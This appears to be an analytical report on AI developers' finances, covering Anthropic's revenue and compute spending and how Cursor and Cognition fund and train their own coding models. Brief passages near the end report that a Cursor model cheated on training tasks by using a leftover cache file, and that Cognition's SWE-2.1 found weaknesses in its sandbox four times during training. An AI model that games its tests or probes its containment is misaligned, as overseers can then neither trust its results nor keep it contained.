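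Anthropic's draft prospectus for its share sale confirms that its revenue is concentrated in a few customers, but does not name them. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Each contributed 12%, Cheng (程, 2026) reported in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* for a Chinese technology outlet. That is about $550 million each, on total revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

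Investors have guessed that the two customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. It is at least plausible that Cursor paid Anthropic $550 million. Cursor's annualised revenue was $100 million at the start of 2025, $500 million in June and $1.2 billion at the end of the year, so its revenue for the whole year was probably about $500 million. At a gross margin between −20% and −30%, it would have spent $600 million or more on models, which is more than the $550 million.

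Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each customers of Anthropic as well as its investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

Anthropic's revenue has since become less concentrated. The company published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and a week later added accounts up to the end of September. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10% of its revenue, and the five largest together supplied about 25%, according to Sacra. In the third quarter alone, the five largest supplied 21%.

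Those five customers still paid Anthropic about $8.3 billion in nine months, more than seven times what the top two paid in all of 2025. Large customers have become less important to Anthropic only because the rest of its business has grown even faster.

### Menlo Ventures' estimate for the whole market

Companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, up from $11.5 billion in 2024, according to the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' report *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). Of the 2025 total, $19 billion went to applications and $12.5 billion to model APIs. The other $5.5 billion went to infrastructure for training models and to tools for managing data and connecting models to other systems.

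Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and one of the report's main findings is that Anthropic leads the market. Menlo surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025, all at companies already using AI. It combined their answers with its own model of the market, built from public information and press reports about individual companies' revenue. The total leaves out spending on chips, on running models on cloud services, and on AI features added to existing software, as well as spending by consumers, who pay for many ChatGPT subscriptions.

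Menlo estimates that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models. That share of the $12.5 billion spent on APIs would be $5 billion, but Anthropic's accounts show revenue of less than $4.6 billion from all sources in 2025. Either the $12.5 billion or the 40% must be too high, perhaps because the estimates reflect the rate of spending at the end of the year rather than the total for the year.

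Dividing the $12.5 billion in API spending by the $19 billion in application spending does not show that application companies spend 66 cents of each dollar on models, because many businesses buy tokens for software they have built themselves. That spending is included in the $12.5 billion but not in the $19 billion. If the API figure also includes tokens bought by application companies, as Menlo's description of APIs as the power behind "all AI applications" suggests, then the $37 billion total counts some dollars twice.

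Menlo breaks down the $19 billion by type of application. Businesses spent $4.0 billion on coding applications, up from $550 million a year earlier. They spent $7.2 billion on general assistants, including ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Work, which the model developers sell themselves, and Microsoft Copilot, which Microsoft sells. The remaining $7.8 billion went to other applications, including medical note-taking ($600 million) and tools for sales and legal work.

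Suppose that coding companies spent a full dollar on models for each dollar of revenue, that the whole price of a general assistant reached a developer, and that all other application companies spent 30 cents per dollar. Developers would then have received about $13.5 billion:

$4.0 billion + $7.2 billion + (0.3 × $7.8 billion) = about $13.5 billion

With *g* at 0.4, developers would have kept about $5.4 billion after serving customers. This is a generous estimate, because Microsoft keeps some of what customers pay for its assistant. Investors put $93.1 billion directly into developers of large language models in 2025, by CB Insights' count, so business spending on applications supplied developers with about 6% as much money as their investors did. That figure excludes consumer subscriptions and companies' direct use of APIs. All three sources of revenue have grown several times over in 2026.

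### Falling token prices

The price of a given level of model ability falls by a factor of about 10 each year according to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or 13 according to Epoch AI (both cited in Nicolas 2026, *The moat is moot*). GPT-3-quality text cost $60 per million tokens in 2021 and 6 cents in 2024. An application company satisfied with last year's quality can therefore cut its model bill by about 90%.

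Many companies want the latest models, and the price of using them has fallen much more slowly. At the prices Sacra lists for autumn 2026, the coding request that cost 24 cents with GPT-4 in March 2023 costs 4.4 cents with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (about 82% less) and 11 cents with its more powerful Fable 5.1 (about 54% less).

Price cuts have not reduced model developers' revenue so far, because customers have used more than enough extra tokens to make up for them. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Much of the growth comes from agents, which may call a model dozens of times to read files, edit them and run tests, whereas a chatbot would have answered once.

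Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described businesses' resistance to AI costs as a threat to Anthropic's main source of income.

When token prices fall, the effect on *a*, the share of each customer's dollar that reaches the model developer, depends on whether the application company or its customers get the savings. If token prices halve and the company keeps its own prices the same, *a* halves. If competition forces the company to halve its prices too, *a* stays the same but customers spend less.

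### Cheap models and several suppliers

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model so anyone can run it. An application company that uses one pays for the chips to run it but usually pays the developer nothing. Menlo estimates that open-weight models had 11% of the business market in 2025, down from 19% in 2024, and that Chinese ones had 1%. Startups used them more readily. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

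Market share probably understates the effect of open-weight models. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that they limit what other developers can charge even when few customers switch to them. A buyer with a credible alternative can bargain for a discount, which lowers the developer's gross margin, and so *g*, even if the developer keeps the customer. Patience's example from October 2026 is a free model from Meta that can run on two desktop computers.

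Some businesses avoid paying for coding applications by using open-source harnesses, which supply a model with files and carry out its commands. The businesses choose the model themselves. In the best case, this has cut coding bills by 97%, according to *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026).

Application companies can also divide their requests among several developers, a practice called routing. Cursor and GitHub Copilot both offer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Claude Opus 4 cost about seven times as much per token for some tasks, according to VentureBeat. Cursor's chief executive praised GPT-5 at the launch.

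Moving a request from Claude to GPT-5 reduces the customer's spending, because GPT-5 is cheaper, but the money still goes to a model developer. A move to an open-weight model cuts developers off from that spending. Most businesses are slower to switch than the price differences would suggest. In an earlier Menlo survey cited by VentureBeat, 66% had upgraded to newer models from their existing supplier instead of changing suppliers.

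### Developers that compete with their customers

Before Anthropic released Claude Code, its executives privately told Cursor's managers that the product was more of a research project than a major commercial effort, according to Bao (鲍). Claude Code became one of Cursor's main competitors within a year. Anthropic had also cut off another coding company, Windsurf, from its models while Windsurf was in talks to be sold. Cursor's managers concluded that they could not rely on Anthropic, and in January 2026 they told staff at an urgent meeting that Cursor had to build its own models.

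A similar dispute has occurred in the legal industry. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. OpenAI also sells its own applications, so switching developers gives a company like Spellbook only limited protection from competition with its supplier.

This kind of competition weakens the link between application companies and developers, but it can strengthen the link between customers and developers. When a customer leaves a profitable application company for Claude Code, Anthropic receives all of each dollar the customer spends instead of a share of it. With *a* at 0.5 and *g* at 0.4, each dollar's contribution doubles from 20 to 40 cents.

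A model company gains less, and may lose money, when it takes a customer from an application company that was selling below cost. When Cursor was spending $1.23 on models for each dollar of revenue, its investors were in effect subsidising Anthropic's sales. If a Cursor customer moves to Claude Code, Anthropic loses that subsidy and may have to cover the shortfall itself. Cursor has estimated that a $200 monthly subscription to Claude Code can use up to $5,000 of computing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*. The estimate comes from a competitor and describes the heaviest possible use, but at a fixed price Anthropic, like Cursor before it, loses money on the customers who use the product most.

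## How model developers turn revenue and investment into research

Investors funded most of Anthropic's research in 2025, but a year later the company was funding most of it from revenue. Its revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 covered all of its computing costs, including those for research, and left $14.4 billion for staff and other costs. OpenAI still spends about twice what it earns.

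Revenue also funds research indirectly, by raising the price a developer can get for its shares. Anthropic raised $95 billion from investors between February and May 2026, more than six times the $14.4 billion it had left from nine months of sales.

### Three budgets from 2025

The table breaks down Epoch AI's estimates of 2025 spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The three columns cover different lengths of time, so only the proportions are comparable.

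| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, January–September | Z.ai, January–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Most research compute that revenue could cover | 44% | 11% | 10% |

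The last row is the revenue left after inference, divided by the cost of research compute. For Anthropic:

$4.5 billion − $2.7 billion = $1.8 billion

$1.8 billion ÷ $4.1 billion = 44%

This is a maximum because it assumes that Anthropic spent all of the remaining $1.8 billion on research compute. The company also had $2.9 billion in staff and other costs, which $1.8 billion would not have covered either. Money from customers and investors is pooled, so nobody can say which of it paid for research compute. But Anthropic spent $5.2 billion more than it earned, and that shortfall exceeded its total spending on research compute.

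The research budget was also larger than $4.1 billion, because part of the $2.9 billion went to researchers' pay. Some of the budget paid for work on safety, which Epoch's categories do not separate from work on capabilities.

Epoch based its Anthropic figures on a December 2025 article in The Information, which reported the company's own "optimistic" projections for the year. According to Sacra, Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $4.4 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch's estimates for inference and research compute total $6.8 billion for the year, which leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter. Anthropic spent about $2.0 billion in the third quarter and $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so Epoch's total is probably about right. The split between research and inference still depends on the press report.

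MiniMax and Z.ai relied on investors far more than Anthropic did. Z.ai spent about $20 on research compute for every dollar it spent on inference, while Anthropic spent about $1.50. The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many customers a developer has, so research takes up more of a small developer's budget. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Most Chinese research therefore needs other sources of funding.

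### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold and its spending on computing and infrastructure grew about fivefold. The table uses Sacra's figures from the filings, and some of the computing figures are calculated from totals and ratios.

| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing as share of revenue | Operating result |
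|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion | 148% | – |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) compare Anthropic's computing contracts to an airline's aircraft leases. Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead and has to pay when the capacity arrives, whether or not customers use it. In the second quarter, revenue rose 144% and computing costs rose 64%, which produced Anthropic's first operating profit. In the third quarter, revenue rose only 47% while computing costs rose 77%, and the profit disappeared.

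The comparison is a good one, except that a developer can use idle chips for experiments, while an airline earns nothing from an empty seat. When customers buy less than Anthropic expected, its researchers may get more computing power for a while, although the company then has less money to pay for it.

The short-term computing that Anthropic blamed for its lower margin made up about half of the third quarter's bill. Anthropic told investors that it "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). TechCrunch linked the weaker margins to deals with smaller cloud companies and said the dip was more likely temporary than lasting, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

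After paying for computing, Anthropic had $7.1 billion left from the quarter's revenue. Staff cost $1.7 billion, including $1.1 billion paid in shares. Matching employees' charitable donations with company shares cost another $2.0 billion. Everything else, probably including payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude, cost about $3.9 billion. These costs added up to more than $7.1 billion, so Anthropic made an operating loss. Computing cost about 16 times as much as the cash payroll, so a developer that wants to do more research mainly has to find more money for chips.

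Excluding share-based pay and the charitable charges, Anthropic made an operating profit of 15% of revenue in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second, Nolan reported. Despite its operating loss, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, whereas they had used $2 billion a year earlier. Perhaps $2.4 billion of the $6.6 billion was interest on investors' money that Anthropic had not yet spent.

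The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, which has almost no bearing on its ability to pay for research. Most of the loss, $94.3 billion, came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and from similar contracts. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed these lenders, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though Anthropic pays no cash.

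### Research and customer service on one bill

Anthropic's figure for computing and infrastructure covers both research and serving customers. The company says its investments in computing support research, model development, customer demand and its own use of Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Outsiders have to estimate the split from the gross margin. The following table does this for the third quarter, assuming that computing was the only direct cost of serving customers.

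| Gross margin | Computing for customers | Computing for research and other uses |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | $9.9 billion | none |
| 60% | $6.8 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 77% | $3.9 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 85% | $2.5 billion | $7.3 billion |

The first row is the lowest margin that fits the accounts, and it must be too low because Anthropic was certainly doing research. Anthropic reportedly projected the 77% margin for 2028. The highest figure is from Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Companies calculate margins in different ways, and a margin that left out free use of Claude, for example, would understate the cost of serving customers.

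Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent an average of about $1 billion a quarter on research compute in 2025. It was spending more than that in the third quarter of 2026 if its gross margin was above 48%, which is likely. At a 60% margin it was spending three times the 2025 average, and at 85% about seven times. Anthropic's customers have clearly paid for a large increase in research, but its size is very uncertain.

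Strauss and O'Reilly, who run the AI Disclosures Project, want American regulators to require AI developers to report numbers that Anthropic does not publish. These include how many tokens its models process for customers, its revenue and cost per token, and how much of its contracted computing capacity is already in use. Oil and gas producers have to report how much they produce, their average price and their average cost per barrel, and Strauss and O'Reilly argue that AI developers should do the same with tokens. They are concerned that investors can't tell whether the new capacity will earn a return. The same numbers would also give a much better estimate of research spending, because the number of tokens multiplied by the cost per token is the cost of serving customers, and most of the remaining computing is research.

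It would still be hard to separate computing for research from computing for inference, because Anthropic's researchers use Claude in their own work. When Claude writes code for an experiment, the computing is technically inference, but its purpose is research. This use may soon be large. Rijo quotes a warning in the filing that Anthropic may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that using AI to build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

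Operating profits will also become harder to compare over time. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the cost as the capacity became available. Strauss and O'Reilly report that it now leases more of the equipment and accounts for it more like an investment, spreading the cost over several years. A future improvement in its operating result might therefore come partly from this change in accounting.

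The growth in total computing is much better documented. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold each year.

### OpenAI's larger losses

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, rather than for answering users or for the final training runs of released models. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by August 2026, according to Sacra, and serving them probably takes a larger share of OpenAI's computing power than serving users did in 2024.

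OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The figures come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. Investors' money had to cover about 62 cents of every dollar OpenAI spent, compared with about 54 cents at Anthropic.

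The gap between the two companies' spending relative to revenue has since grown much wider. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion, almost three times that of a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for each dollar it earned. Anthropic's comparable figure was about 85 cents, although the two companies may not make the same adjustments.

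Much of OpenAI's loss comes from computing. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Spread evenly over the year, that is $12.5 billion a quarter, more than its third-quarter revenue. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that, according to OpenAI, businesses now supply more than half of its revenue. OpenAI is therefore moving towards the kind of customer that made Anthropic's growth possible.

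OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". Sacra puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $80 billion for the end of October, but comparing the two figures makes Anthropic look somewhat larger relative to OpenAI than it is. Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, and over two fifths of its revenue is from customers who buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, as Strauss and O'Reilly point out. Axios reported in October that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI was an attempt to count its sales the same way.

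Google DeepMind's research, by contrast, depends much less on selling language models, because Google can pay for it from advertising and its other businesses. Epoch AI's median estimates suggest that OpenAI had slightly more computing power than DeepMind at the end of 2025, but DeepMind's could have been anywhere between the equivalent of 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The range is wide because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other uses of AI.

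### How revenue raises the price of shares

Investors buy shares in a developer for the profits they expect it to make. They estimate those profits partly from its current revenue and how fast that revenue is growing, so a developer with more revenue can raise more money by selling the same fraction of the company.

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which included the new money. Its run-rate revenue reached $47 billion that month, according to Fortune (2026). The investors therefore valued the company at about 20.5 times its run-rate revenue and received about 6.7% of it. The amount raised is the product of three numbers:

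money raised = *s* × *m* × *R*

Here *s* is the share of the company sold, *m* is the ratio of valuation to run-rate revenue, and *R* is run-rate revenue. For the May round, 0.067 × 20.5 × $47 billion gives about $65 billion. At the same ratio, one more dollar of annual revenue would have added $20.50 to Anthropic's valuation and about $1.38 to the money it raised.

A growing developer can do this several times, as Anthropic's last three private rounds show. The multiple for February is too high because it uses January revenue, and revenue was already well above that level by February.

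| Round | Raised | Valuation | Share sold | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | $5 billion (August) | 37 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | $9 billion (January) | 42 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | $47 billion (May) | 21 |

Anthropic sold roughly the same share of itself in each funding round, and the amount it raised per round grew fivefold in eight months. Its valuation as a multiple of revenue fell by almost half over the period, but revenue growth more than made up for this. Between the end of 2025 and May 2026, its run-rate revenue rose by $38 billion and it raised $95 billion, or $2.50 for each dollar of new annual revenue. Excluding the $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier, the figure is $2.10. Investors were also paying for Anthropic's models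 and staff, so revenue growth doesn't account for all of the money raised.

At a gross margin of 60%, Anthropic would need about four years to earn $2.50 in gross profit from each dollar of annual sales. Investors provide the money at once, when the company may need it for a training run. In return, they get a permanent stake in the company.

By the same arithmetic, spending on applications can help a model developer raise more money than it contributes in gross profit. Cursor, a coding company, may have been paying Anthropic $550 million a year in 2025. At a gross margin of 40%, Anthropic would have kept about $220 million after the cost of serving Cursor's requests. At September's multiple of 37 times revenue, the same payments would have supported about $20 billion of Anthropic's valuation and $1.4 billion of the $13 billion it raised. Cursor's investors were covering its losses at the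 time, so some of their money paid for Anthropic's tokens, and Anthropic could show the resulting revenue to its own investors as evidence of demand.

That calculation assumes that investors value all revenue equally, but a cautious investor would pay less for sales to a customer that was losing money and had good reason to build its own models.

Very little of the money raised in 2026 has paid for research so far. Anthropic said the May round would support safety and interpretability research, more computing power, and its products and partnerships, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026). But its operations have been bringing in cash, and most of what it raised is still in the bank. For now, the money mainly lets Anthropic make commitments that its revenue alone could not support.

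### When growth slows

A developer can raise less money even while its revenue is rising if investors expect slower growth. In a hypothetical example, investors expect a developer's shares to be worth 5 times its annual revenue in two years, when it has matured. If they expect revenue to double each year until then, they can pay 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times current revenue, ignoring the return they want for waiting. If they expect 50% annual growth instead, they can pay only 5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 11.25 times current revenue.

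Here, growth of 50% a year cuts the multiple by 44%, to 11.25, even though such growth would be extraordinary in most industries. At that multiple, Anthropic's revenue in May would have implied a valuation of about $529 billion, and selling 6.7% of the company would have raised about $35 billion instead of $65 billion. To raise the full $65 billion, Anthropic would have had to sell almost twice as large a share of the company.

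Rising revenue can make up for a falling valuation multiple, as it did for Anthropic between February and May. If revenue grows 50% between two rounds, the developer raises less from selling the same stake only if the multiple falls by more than a third.

OpenAI has had a milder version of this problem. Its heavy spending on computing had reduced demand for its shares by April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Axios. Investors then preferred Anthropic, which had spent less. Spending far ahead of revenue can therefore make a developer's next funding round harder to raise.

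Anthropic's slowdown is too recent to settle the matter. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, but Azhar (2026) argues in *Madness and mayhem* that this only returned the company to the market's pace. By his figures, total AI revenue is 4.2 times what it was a year ago, equivalent to growth of about 43% a quarter. However, Anthropic's annualised revenue, which quarterly revenue tends to follow with a delay, grew more slowly. It rose only 23% in three months, from $65 billion at the end of July to $80 billion at the end of October.

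Investors have not been deterred so far. Sacra gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic's public offering in November, or about 19 times annualised revenue, slightly below the multiple in May.

A longer slowdown would reduce both sources of research money at once. Anthropic would have less left from sales after paying for the computing it has already agreed to buy, and investors would offer less for its shares just as it needed more from them. Its existing contracts require payments of about $70 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If revenue levelled off at $80 billion a year, those payments would take about 87% of it. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to make payments of that size for almost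 two years without any revenue.

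## Model research that application companies pay for themselves

Some application companies train their own models, so part of their money pays for capabilities research without passing through OpenAI or Anthropic. The best-documented cases are Cursor and Cognition, which each took a model published by another developer and trained it further on programming. Their models came close to frontier models on some coding tests, for far less money than a large developer spends. The computing for Cursor's Composer 2.5 probably cost between $60 million and $200 million, less than Anthropic now spends on computing in two days.

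### Why a company with a large token bill trains a model

Training has a fixed cost, while the savings grow with the company's token bill. Suppose a coding company spends $600 million a year on outside models, roughly what Cursor was spending in 2025. It trains its own model for $60 million, moves 30% of its requests to that model, and serves them at a quarter of the old cost. Each year it saves:

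0.3 × $600 million × 0.75 = $135 million

The savings cover the cost of training in about five months. A company with a token bill of $10 million would save $2.25 million a year and need more than 26 years to recover that cost, by which time the model would be obsolete.

A cost reduction of this size is plausible. According to Cursor figures reported by The Decoder, Composer 2.5 costs less than a dollar per task on Cursor's own benchmark, while competing models cost up to $11. At list prices, the coding request that costs 4.4 cents with Claude Opus 5.5 costs about half a cent with Composer 2.5.

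Customers also like fast models. *More Devins in More Places* reports that Cognition's SWE-1.6, which generates up to 950 tokens a second, became the most used model in Windsurf, the code editor Cognition owns. Cursor had a further reason to develop its own models, because it no longer trusted Anthropic as a supplier.

### Cursor's Composer models

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the method in unusual detail. Cursor compared several open-weight models on its own code and chose Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. It continued the model's ordinary training on a large collection of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely.

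The tasks resembled real Cursor sessions, and the model worked with the same tools it would have in the product. For each task it made several attempts, and training compared each attempt's score with the group's average:

advantage = score of this attempt − average score of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed and success counts as 1, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and become more likely, while the failures have −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A company therefore needs a steady supply of harder tasks as its model improves.

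Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, a test drawn from the work of Cursor's engineers, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, Composer 2 scored 61.7 and Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3. As one would expect, the gain was larger on CursorBench, which more closely resembled the training.

For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor kept the same starting model and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type of task described in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by using a leftover cache file to work out what the deleted code had looked like.

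Reported results for Cursor's Composer 2.5 model vary by tester. Cursor reported a score of 79.8% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a test of fixing bugs in open-source software, while its competitor Cognition reported 71.6% for the same model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says that Artificial Analysis, an outside testing company, ranked it third among coding agents.

Cursor's research has since become part of the research of a large developer, SpaceX. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor in April 2026 and that the two began training models together. In July, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) described the first of these models. By September, their Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on a newer version of CursorBench, compared with 51.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, whose tokens cost at least five times as much, according to SpaceXAI's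 *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that SpaceX renamed the Cursor product Grok Build at the end of November.

### Cognition's SWE models

Cognition is still independent, and its research has grown quickly. Its early reinforcement learning used 32 Nvidia H200 chips, according to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026). By July 2026 it was training SWE-1.7 on clusters of chips across three continents (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, *SWE-1.7*, 2026). The table compares three of Cognition's models with the models it built them from, using two versions of its own coding benchmark, FrontierCode.

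| Model | Starting model | Benchmark | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 (July 2026) | Kimi K2.7 Code | FrontierCode 1.1 | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| SWE-2 (September 2026) | Kimi K3 | FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| SWE-2 Flash (November 2026) | Inkling-Small | FrontierCode 2.0 | 3.2% | 24.0% |

SWE-2 gained least because Moonshot had already trained Kimi K3 extensively on coding tasks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) describes a much larger gain on a small model from the American developer Thinking Machines. SWE-2 Flash roughly equalled SWE-2, a model ten times its size, on FrontierCode 2.0.

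Cognition trains its models to be cheap as well as capable. The reward for each attempt, given in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), is:

*R* = *S* − *λC*

Here *S* is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, *C* is its cost, and *λ* sets how heavily cost counts. With *λ* at 0.1 per dollar, a success that costs $2 earns 0.8 and one that costs $5 earns 0.5. Cognition uses a different *λ* for each effort level customers can select. SWE-2 matched the frontier only on some kinds of work. It came within a point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at 64% lower cost, but scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

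The next version, SWE-2.1, narrowed the gap. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (24 November 2026), it raised the FrontierCode 2.0 score from 24.1 to 41.3 in under eleven weeks, compared with 47.3 for Claude Opus 5.5. When an application company specialises a published model, the model's developer keeps improving it too. Moonshot's own updated model, Kimi K3.1, scored only 19.9 on FrontierCode 2.0 but beat SWE-2.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.1, by 59.7 to 50.0.

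Some of the new abilities go well beyond helping programmers. SWE-2.1 scored 80.0 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 36.1 for SWE-2. Four times during training, it found new weaknesses in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Cognition had set up an alarm for such escapes, and its researchers responded each time.

### What the training costs

Neither company publishes its training budget, but Cursor has disclosed enough for a rough estimate. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, Cursor's training accounts for 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5 and Moonshot's work on the starting model for the other 15%. Cursor therefore used about 5.7 times as much computing as Moonshot.

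Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations for each token and each parameter (internal number) that the model uses to process it. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, and Moonshot reported training it on about 30 trillion tokens in all:

6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion = about 6 × 10²⁴ operations

Cursor's share would then be about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the work would take about 24 million chip-hours and cost about $60 million at $2.50 an hour. Reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently than ordinary training, so the true cost could be three times as high. The estimate leaves out staff and abandoned experiments.

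Even $200 million is about 5% of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025. Cognition's budget is harder to estimate, but $1 billion would pay for only nine days of Anthropic's computing at its recent rate of spending.

Training a model that competes with frontier models beyond coding costs much more. Cursor said in May that it and SpaceX were training a larger model from scratch with ten times the total computing of Composer 2.5. By the same arithmetic, that run would cost at least $700 million. Cursor had only just stopped losing money on its customers and would have struggled to pay for it alone.

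### Suppliers of practice tasks and data

Developers and application companies also buy training material from specialist suppliers. The fastest-growing product is the environment, a simulated workplace for training models. It might contain a copy of an online shop, an instruction to return an order, the tools to do it, and a program that checks whether the model succeeded. Other suppliers hire doctors, lawyers or programmers to write tasks and grade answers.

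The largest buyers are the model developers. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (September 2025) cited a report by The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. TechCrunch also reported that Surge, which supplies data to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024. Mercor, which recruits experts for the same kind of work, raised $350 million in October 2025 at a $10 billion valuation. A developer's payments to Surge are already part of its research budget, so only investors' money in the suppliers adds to research funding.

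Application companies buy training data and environments on a smaller scale. Applied Compute, which has raised $80 million in a round led by the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, prepared the data and environment for Cognition's bug-finding model, SWE-check. Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026) reports that the model finds bugs ten times faster. Cognition acknowledges that SWE-check is less capable than frontier models on problems unlike those it was trained on.

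Cursor and Cognition also make many tasks themselves. Cognition tripled its number of environments for SWE-2, and Cursor uses earlier versions of Composer to set up environments for later versions. Cursor also trains Composer on its own users' reactions to the model's work, data that no supplier can sell, and releases improved versions several times a day.

### Better software around the same model

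An application company can also get better results from a model without training it, by giving it a search tool, keeping notes for it between steps, or letting it try a problem several times and choosing the best answer. Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early case for these methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They measured each method by its "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If adding a search tool helps as much as training with five times the compute would, its gain is 5.

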